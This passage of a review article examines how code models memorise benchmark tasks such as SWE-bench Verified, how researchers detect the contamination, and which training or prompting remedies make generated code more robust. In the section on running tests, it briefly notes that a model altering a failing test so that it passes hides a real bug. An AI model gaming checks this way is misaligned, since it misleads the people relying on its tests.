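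Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorisation in these results, one of individual tasks and one that favours the 12 projects in general. The chart supports only the first, because newer issues from those projects did no better than issues from elsewhere. (The paper's text gives different ranges, 50% to 68% for the newer issues and below 53% for the other projects, which would fit the second claim better.)

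In another test, the models saw only the code that comes before a bug fix, without the issue, and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the real fix word for word in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Short fixes can match by chance, and Liang and colleagues don't report this test for newer tasks, so the share of matches due to recall is unknown.

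They did make that comparison when models had to rewrite whole functions that the researchers had deleted from a file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's functions matched the real fixed version, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) On the newer issues, most models' functions resembled the buggy version more than the fixed one, as one would expect if their training data included the old code but not the fix.

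A model can also succeed unexpectedly because the task description gives the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches that GPT-4 produced with SWE-agent. For about a third of them, the issue report already contained the complete solution, so the model needed neither memory nor much reasoning.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

The clearest examples from newer models appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue report doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

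OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to find a prompt that would bring out remembered details. A second model judged each reply, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had itself given away too much. People reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published:

- GPT-5.2 received a short hint from a task description and reproduced the code change in the fix.
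- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the deleted code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID, and gave details of the description and the exact change to a text-matching pattern.

These replies are hard to explain unless the model had already seen the material. They don't show that a developer trained its model on the benchmark itself, because the same fixes and discussions are public on GitHub, and later versions of each library contain the fixed code. But where the model saw the answer matters little for a test of problem-solving.

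OpenAI says all three models could do this for "certain tasks" but doesn't say how many. Chen and colleagues, whose renaming experiment on SWE-bench Verified is described above, tried to count such tasks. Human experts revealed each issue report to a model piece by piece and checked whether the model's replies contained details it hadn't yet seen. For every model, they found clear evidence of leaked data in more than 65% of the tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled the patch or the tests.

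The larger figure includes tasks where a model named the right file or function but nothing more. Some of those answers must be informed guesses, since models also name the right file for about half of newer issues. The 18% is better evidence, but having experts judge a set of new tasks in the same way would show how often they mistake a good guess for recall.

The audit also shows that exposure and faulty tests can reinforce each other. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had often failed and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests import a function by a name that does not appear in the issue report. A model that solves the problem correctly fails such a test unless it happens to use the same name, but a model that remembers the fix can pass. Exposure therefore helps most on the least fair tasks, so pass rates on those tasks are a poor way to compare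 models' skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete patch. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of frontier models on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from wider exposure to the tasks.

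### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have seen a problem that didn't exist when its training data was collected. Researchers can therefore compare its pass rate on older and newer problems without changing any wording.

Jain and colleagues found that the base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September. Results on the other contest sites in LiveCodeBench stayed fairly smooth over the same months. Exposure to LeetCode solutions is therefore a more likely explanation than harder problems, which should have lowered results on the other sites too.

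*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces and the mathematics site Project Euler, and recorded how often each problem appeared on GitHub. Among problems released before the models' training cutoff of September 2021, those that appeared more often had higher pass rates. This link was not statistically significant for problems released after the cutoff. Harder problems had lower pass rates in both periods.

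This helps to rule out that popular problems are just easier, since the link should then have continued after the cutoff. But that later evidence is weaker, because there were fewer problems (only 73 from Project Euler) and people had had less time to copy them.

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it instead of inferring its contents. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) used this approach and found traces of MBPP and HumanEval in the Stack, a public collection of code, even after a filter had removed passages that matched the benchmarks' text. A developer's statement that it filtered out a benchmark therefore does not prove that the model never saw it.

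Some comparisons find no drop. *EvoOtter* (2026), a tool that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs, succeeded on 48.1% of 162 tasks from before Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff and 54.6% of 227 tasks from after it. This difference could easily be chance. The paper suggests that the newer tasks may be easier, which could hide any benefit from the model having seen the older ones. Every comparison by date has this weakness, because problems from different years also differ in ways other than age.

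### Measuring a "memorisation advantage"

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to measure memorisation from a model's sensitivity to small edits, without knowing its training data. They define the memorisation advantage of a model M as

$$ma(M, x, y) = \left|p_\theta(y \mid x) - p_\theta(y \mid x')\right|$$

Here x is an input that appeared in the training data with its answer y, and x′ is a similar input that did not. The advantage is how much the model's probability of giving y changes when x′ replaces x.

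The difficulty is that nobody outside the company that trained a model usually knows which inputs are familiar. Djiré and colleagues therefore measure something else:

1. They create five versions of an input, each further from the original than the last.
2. The model gives three answers to the original and to each version.
3. They average the scores of the three answers at each level.
4. The sensitivity is the largest fall from one level to the next.

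If m_j is the average score at level j, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j \left(m_j - m_{j+1}\right)$$

(The paper first defines m as a distance from the reference answer, for which a fall would be an improvement. Its algorithm uses a performance score, which fits the rest of the description.)

Suppose one task's scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another's are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Both lose 0.5 in total, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the second only 0.1. The method assumes that when the input changes, performance drops suddenly if it relies on memorised content and gradually if it relies on general knowledge. Djiré and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-4o, which abruptly lost its ability to complete a Shakespeare poem as they corrupted the text, but declined slowly on a recent BBC article.

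Researchers tested eight open code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, including StarCoder, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 19 benchmarks. For code-writing tasks, they had a language model paraphrase the description. For tasks that take code as input, they gave random names to more and more of the variables.

| Task | Edit | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Paraphrase | 0.2–0.4 |
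| Writing tests | Random variable names | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing programs | Random variable names | 0.2–0.4 on Defects4J, 0.5–0.8 on the others |
| Detecting security flaws | Random variable names | Below 0.1 on CVEFixes, 0.4–0.8 on the others |
| Summarising code | Random variable names | Below 0.3 |

The difference between writing tests and writing code was statistically significant. Djiré and colleagues suggest that writing tests is harder to generalise because it requires a deeper understanding of the code.

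But the two tasks received different edits. In the function-level experiments described earlier, careful paraphrases had almost no average effect, while random identifiers lowered Codex's solve rate sharply. The difference in edits could produce the same pattern here even if writing tests were no more fragile than writing code. Summaries had low sensitivity to renaming, but missing a detail is less likely to make a summary wrong than a test. A fairer comparison would rename the variables in a set of programs and ask the same models both to test each program and to complete a half-finished version of it.

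### Can sensitivity alone show memory?

Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be highly sensitive either because it memorised the original or because it learned too little to handle the variants. Their measure can't be used to distinguish these causes because it compares original inputs with edited ones, while the definition compares seen inputs with unseen ones.

Low sensitivity is inconclusive too. Defects4J, a set of bugs from real Java projects, and CVEFixes, a set of security fixes, are both public, and researchers have often suspected that models trained on them. Djiré and colleagues suggest that sensitivity was low because the models generalise from this data instead of memorising it. But they also say it could be low because a model that has seen many copies of something learns to recognise it despite small changes. In that case, the tasks the model remembers best would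 look the most robust.

Two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, allow a partial check of the method because the paper lists them as part of StarCoder's training data. StarCoder's sensitivity on APPS was unusually high, at about 0.8, as expected if the method works, but the paper reports no such peak on CodeContest. LBPP, a benchmark whose creators wrote new problems to avoid leaks, could have shown how sensitive models are to tasks they haven't seen, but the paper doesn't use it this way.

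Random variation can also make a model look sensitive to wording, because the measure takes the largest of several differences. Suppose the score is pass or fail, and a model solves a task 90% of the time whatever the wording. With three answers at each of six levels, the largest fall between neighbouring levels will average about 0.29. For a task that the model solves half the time, it will average about 0.51. The paraphrases have no effect in either case, but the second task looks much more sensitive.

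These values are within the ranges reported for writing code and writing tests. Djiré and colleagues repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results, which makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the upward bias. The real bias is probably smaller than in this example because they used a low temperature of 0.3. They also describe the score as a form of edit distance, which varies less than a pass-or-fail result. Giving a model six identical copies of each input would show how much sensitivity appears without any edit.

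### An experiment that would separate the causes

The experiment would compare tasks the model has seen with new ones, and would test each task in its original, reworded and altered versions, as in the prediction table. The model would attempt every version many times. People would also solve a sample of the variants, which would expose faulty tests and variants that are harder than they look.

Matching the groups is the hardest part, because old and new problems differ in topic, style and difficulty. Someone who trains a model could avoid this difficulty by writing a set of new problems and adding a random half of them to the training data. Apart from chance differences, the two halves would then differ only in whether the model had trained on them.

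The altered tasks would also show whether memory does harm or merely raises the score on the original. These hypothetical results illustrate the difference.

| Tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| New | 60% | 45% |
| Seen, memory helps only with the original | 80% | 45% |
| Seen, memory also misleads | 80% | 30% |

In the second row, the pass rate falls by 35 points, more than twice the fall for new tasks. But the model does just as well on altered versions of tasks it has seen as on altered versions of new ones. Remembering the original makes the altered task harder only in the third row. A study that reports only the fall can't distinguish the second row from the third, and neither can an index based on the fall, such as the Harmful Memorization Index.

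No published study has run the whole experiment, but several have run parts of it.

| Study | Seen and new tasks | Rewording or harmless edits | Altering edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (repositories) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues (AlgoBench) | By year of publication | No | Yes |
| Lai and colleagues (DS-1000) | Heavily copied and less copied | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (code rewriting) | No | Yes | Yes |
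| Haroon and colleagues (test writing) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mahmud and colleagues (repositories) | No | Yes | No |

Mahmud and colleagues come closest to the necessary reruns, with 20 runs on each unchanged repository.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct test with harmless edits. Their four changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 11.2 points. When they applied the same changes to 110 tasks created after the model's release, the resolve rate stayed at 17.27%. They conclude that the changes don't make a task harder to solve and that the earlier drop came from removing familiar cues.

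The pass rates support this only weakly. A rate of 17.27% is only 19 of the 110 tasks. A drop in the same proportion as before would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small. The number of actions the agent took is more informative, because it rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new tasks. If the replacement names were simply worse, the agent should have needed many more actions on both sets.

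But a model can be familiar with a project without having memorised the task. An engineer who had worked with Django for years would slow down if someone renamed its classes, even on a new task. Chen and colleagues found that, among the new tasks, the number of actions rose more in old and widely used repositories, where the model could know the code but not the fix. Renaming also lowered the quality of GPT-5.4-mini's answers to questions about three projects outside SWE-bench, by about 4 points out of 100.

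For edits that alter the task, Song and colleagues divided the AlgoBench problems by year. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024. It solved 44.2% and 40.7% of the altered versions, respectively. The gap between original and altered problems shrank from 38.2 points for 2020 to 23.1 points for 2024.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to memorisation, but most of it remains for the 2024 problems, which came out after GPT-4o's official training cutoff in late 2023. The remaining gap probably arises because the altered versions are harder. Memory of the 2020 solutions could account for about 15 of the 38 points, assuming that the original problems were equally difficult in both years and so were the altered ones. There is also no sign that memorisation hurt performance, since the model did slightly better on altered versions of the older problems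 than on altered versions of the newer ones. This estimate is rough because the paper's figures for GPT-4o vary between tables, from no gap on 11 pilot problems to 27 points in the main results.

In the DS-1000 experiment, Codex's pass rate on the heavily copied numpy-100 exercises fell 27 points more after edits that altered the task than after harmless edits. On Stack Overflow questions, the difference was only about 6 points. Recall would produce this pattern, but the Stack Overflow questions were public too, the two sets contain different kinds of problem, and there were only 20 numpy exercises.

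The gap in the evidence is widest for test writing. *EvoOtter* compares older and newer tasks without editing them, and Haroon and colleagues edit programs but have no newer ones for comparison.

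## What makes generated code and tests more robust?

Researchers have tried to make models more robust by training them on edited tasks, cleaning up the prompt, and giving them ways to check their own work. Several of these methods reduce the losses from harmless edits, though often by less than the headline figures. Each study of new training methods or cleaner prompts tested either only edits that preserve the task's meaning or only edits that change it.

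### Training on edited prompts

The simplest remedy is to include edited prompts in the training data and teach the model to answer them correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, found that this needs some care. A code model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

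where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If the text contains typos and dead code, minimising this loss also teaches the model to write typos and dead code. CodeFort therefore leaves such tokens out of the sum. The model still reads them, but it gets no credit for predicting them.

CodeFort also distinguishes edits that should change the model's output from edits that shouldn't. Replacing a word in the description with a synonym leaves the same program correct. But if the loop variable is renamed from `i` to `b` in the first half of a program, the second half must also use `b`, because the original ending would crash.

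The best combination of methods kept each original example in the training batch next to its edited copy. It also penalised the model when its predictions for the two versions differed at tokens the edit hadn't changed. For the CodeGen models of 2022, the average worst-case pass rate rose from 14.8% to 21.7%, and the Robust Drop for syntax edits fell from 95% to 55%.

A gain like this could also come from the extra training itself, whatever the prompts looked like. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller dataset, in this case 30,087 programming instructions with answers. They did this once with the clean instructions and many times with versions containing typos, synonyms,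 changes of tense and machine-translated paraphrases. One model appears twice, at two levels of numerical precision. The table gives average results on HumanEval, with a mixture of all the edits in both training and testing.

| | Original prompts | Edited prompts | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 26.1% | 6.2% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on clean instructions | 30.9% | 26.3% | 12.8% |
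| Fine-tuned on edited instructions | 29.9% | 26.8% | 8.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised scores on edited prompts by 20.1 points. Fine-tuning on edited instructions raised them by 20.6 points, but scores on the original prompts were one point lower than with clean instructions. On these averages, a user would benefit from the edited training data only if more than about two-thirds of their prompts contained such edits.

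The improvement looks larger when measured by relative drop, but that drop can shrink because a model gets worse at the original prompts. The accuracy gap between original and edited prompts narrowed by 1.5 points, and 1 point of that came from lower accuracy on the originals.

The effect also varied by model. At full precision, CodeLlama-7B gained 3.9 points on edited prompts and lost 2.4 on the originals. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the five, did worse on both, falling from 51.5% to 50.0% on the originals and from 45.2% to 42.4% on the edited prompts. For the smallest StarCoder model, the edited data helped mainly with typos and capitalisation changes, where the pass rate rose from 14.3% to 16.6%. With synonyms and paraphrases, the pass rate rose by at most 0.3 points.

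The pass rate of the models without fine-tuning fell by more than three-quarters, which is suspicious because the six open models in the NLPerturbator experiment, including StarCoder, lost only a few percent on average from similar edits. Something besides the wording, such as the prompt layout, may also have changed. Fine-tuning of any kind could teach a model to handle an unfamiliar layout, which would explain why fine-tuning on clean instructions produced almost all of the improvement.

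Liu and colleagues recommend editing 50% to 70% of the training examples. They found that doubling the dataset improved robustness for most models, while tripling it added little more. But their only clean dataset was the original size, so the benefit of doubling may come from more training rather than more edited prompts. In their preliminary tests, performance was notably worse in Java and C++ than in Python.

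### Imitating solutions or rewarding programs that work

In all the training described so far, the model imitates existing text. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the Harmful Memorization Index, compared this kind of training with reinforcement learning. Their supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a reference solution. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method, the model writes its own programs and receives a reward of 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. PPO also limits how far training can move the model from its starting point.

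Each model was trained on 912 BigCodeBench tasks and tested on the other 228, in both original and altered form. For two Qwen-2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning raised the pass rate on the original tasks, but it also raised an index that combines the fall in pass rate on altered tasks with similarity to the original solutions. PPO kept the index near or below its starting level with a competitive pass rate. With supervised training beyond the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the code-specialised Qwen model solved 97 original tasks instead of 93, but its index rose from 0.186 to 0.222.

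Zhang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can make a model more brittle when a task changes. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The pass rates and relative drops they report for that model let readers calculate how many of the 228 tasks each version solved.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Similarity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59 | 37 | 0.19 | 0.072 |
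| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 35 | 0.41 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.22 | 0.080 |

The model solved four more original tasks and two fewer altered ones after supervised fine-tuning, and two more of each after PPO. Differences this small could easily be chance. Similarity changed much more, more than doubling after supervised fine-tuning. If it had stayed at 0.19, the index would have risen only to 0.085, about the same as after PPO.

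Similarity was likely to rise anyway, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write like BigCodeBench's reference solutions, and the index measures how much the model's programs resemble other reference solutions from the same benchmark. The model may write both its correct and its incorrect programs in that style. For Llama, then, the evidence that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's coding style is much stronger than the evidence that it causes more failures on altered tasks.

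There are still reasons to expect the two methods to differ. For example, the reference solution for the word-counting task may contain `>=` where the model gives `>` a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning treats this as one wrong token among twenty or so and gives the rest of the program full credit. Under PPO, the program gets no reward if the tests include a word of exactly n letters. A correct program in an unusual style gets full reward under PPO but little credit in supervised fine-tuning.

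This follows from how the two methods score a program, but it is conjecture that the scoring explains the results. PPO may simply have changed the models less, since it limits how much they can change and Llama's similarity score barely moved. Neither method used altered tasks in training, and PPO gives a memorized solution the same reward as one the model worked out. Training a model to imitate its own programs that passed the tests could help separate these explanations. If it then behaved like the PPO model, the source of the examples would matter more than the reward.

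### Repairing the description first

Some remedies correct the task description instead of changing the model. Rabbi and colleagues had Magicoder, one of the six models in their multi-language study, repair each reworded description before code was generated from it. Without this repair, Magicoder solved 63% of the original Java problems, but only 38% in all five versions with random typos and 36% in all five versions with synonyms.

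The repairs brought only marginal gains for simple edits and sometimes made results worse for edits that affected the meaning of words. A likely reason is that a typo such as "wrods" has one obvious correction, while a badly chosen synonym may have several plausible ones. If an automatic tool has turned "odd numbers" into "queer numbers", the repairing model has to guess the original wording. A wrong guess produces a fluent description of a different task, with no sign of the error for the next step to detect. Magicoder did all the repairs, and a stronger model might guess better.

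### Simplifying formulas

A formula leaves less room for guessing, because fixed rules can simplify it without changing what it means. Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested this on prompts that ask for C programs based on a formula. One prompt might ask for a program that takes a and b and finds x in

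$$a \times x + b = 0$$

Adding a to both sides gives an equivalent equation that looks less familiar:

$$a \times x + a + b = a$$

Before the model sees the prompt, a program simplifies the formula:

1. It moves everything to the left-hand side, which gives a × x + a + b − a = 0.
2. It cancels +a against −a, which gives a × x + b = 0.

The model then receives the equation in its original form.

Sarker and colleagues used 52 prompts and applied one to five such edits to each formula, producing about 4,000 edited prompts. They compared each generated program with a correct reference program on 100 random inputs. Their "syntactic robustness degree" is the share of edited formulas for which the two programs agree, so it measures average-case rather than worst-case robustness.

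Simplification raised this share from 54.05% to 74.42%, averaged over four models, two of which also ran with extra reasoning instructions. The gains ranged from 10.6 to 37.6 percentage points, and the simplified prompts did about as well as the originals.

The edits did the most harm when the model had to do some mathematics, such as solving for x. Robustness averaged 43% on those prompts, compared with 84% when the model only had to copy the formula into code. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost only about 2 points under the most damaging kind of edit, so simplification could help it only slightly.

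The test also favoured the simplification rules, because they largely undo the edits the researchers had made. Users rarely make edits such as adding the same term to both sides of an equation before asking for a program. Testing the rules on formulas from textbooks or existing software would show whether they help with the variety that occurs in practice.

Even fixed rules can change the meaning in a special case. One rule removes a common factor, turning a × (x − 2) = 0 into x − 2 = 0. If a is zero, every x solves the first equation, but only 2 solves the second. As printed, the rule excludes zero for written numbers but not for coefficients such as a, whose value the program receives at run time. Some prompts avoid the problem by stating that no input is zero.

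### Reasoning, running and asking

Sarker and colleagues also tried telling the model to solve the problem step by step. This raised GPT-4o's average robustness from 83.9% to 87.4%, a much smaller gain than simplification gave the weaker models. Extra instructions sometimes backfired with GPT-3.5, which wrote only a comment in 22 cases under a more elaborate prompting method.

Running the code gives the model more reliable feedback if there is something to compare the output with. Suppose the task is changed to counting words with more than n letters, and it includes an example in which "cat" and "horse" with n = 3 give 1. If the model writes `>=` out of habit, the code will return 2, and the model can use the mismatch to correct it. Without the example, the model has to write its own test, and the same habit may make it put 2 as the expected result.

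Sarker and colleagues note that systems such as AgentCoder, which repeatedly test and revise their programs, solve over 90% of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP. But these systems need several model calls per problem and rely on sample inputs and outputs. They were also scored on the problems' standard wording, so the scores don't measure how well they handle reworded or altered problems.

Letting a model run the tests it writes should remove much of the residual alignment that Haroon and colleagues found, because the model can correct tests that fail. But if the alteration is a bug, changing a failing test so that it passes hides the bug.

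Haroon and colleagues propose showing the model the difference between the old and new versions of a program, but they haven't tested this. Pointing out a change from `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)` in the prompt would make it hard to overlook, but wouldn't show whether the programmer intended it. Charoosaei and colleagues included such differences in their prompts, and the model still mostly accepted the faulty code. A sentence of explanation, such as "the last entry is an end marker", would indicate which result the programmer intended.

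When a description is unclear, the model can ask the user. In the RealSWE experiment, leaving the desired behaviour out of bug reports lowered agents' scores by 8 points, so a question that got the user to supply it could recover up to about that much. A model that asked about every request could recover as much, but it would annoy users whose requests were already clear. An evaluation of asking questions should therefore include clear requests and count the needless questions.

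### When a remedy hides a real change

Training on reworded prompts rewards a model for giving the same program when the text changes, so it may also learn to ignore edits that change the task. "More than n letters" differs from "at least n letters" by less than many paraphrases differ from their originals, so a model could learn to write the same program for both. These hypothetical pass rates show why a test that only includes edits that preserve the task would miss the problem.

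| | Original | Reworded | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| After learning to read more carefully | 80% | 78% | 68% |
| After learning to ignore small edits | 80% | 78% | 40% |

The two trained models look equally robust to rewording, but the second is much worse for anyone whose task differs from the familiar one.

Faulty training data would make a model more likely to ignore real changes to a task. Automatic tools sometimes change a prompt's meaning by accident, and if the target program stays the same, the model learns to ignore the change. Liu and colleagues describe their synonym edits as subtly altering the semantics while preserving the overall meaning, which is risky when a task depends on one word. Prompt repair carries a similar risk, because the model might "correct" an unusual requirement to match a familiar exercise.

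Formula simplification largely avoids this problem. If someone changes the edited equation above to a × x + a + b = b, the same rules reduce it to a × x + a = 0, which has a different solution. Simplification preserves the change because the rules are mathematical and don't depend on what the equation resembles.

The table shows which kinds of edit each study used to test its remedy.

| Remedy | Study | Harmless edits | Altering edits |
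|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | CodeFort | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on edited prompts | Liu and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning and PPO | Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Repairing the description | Rabbi and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Simplifying formulas | Sarker and colleagues | Yes | No |

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing both. They had a set of harmlessly reworded tasks but report results on it only for the standard Qwen models, not the ones they trained with supervised fine-tuning or PPO. Running the trained models on the reworded tasks would complete the comparison without new data. Their altered tasks could also be used for training. A model could learn from reworded prompts paired with the same program and altered prompts paired with a different one, so that it could no longer do well by ignoring every edit.
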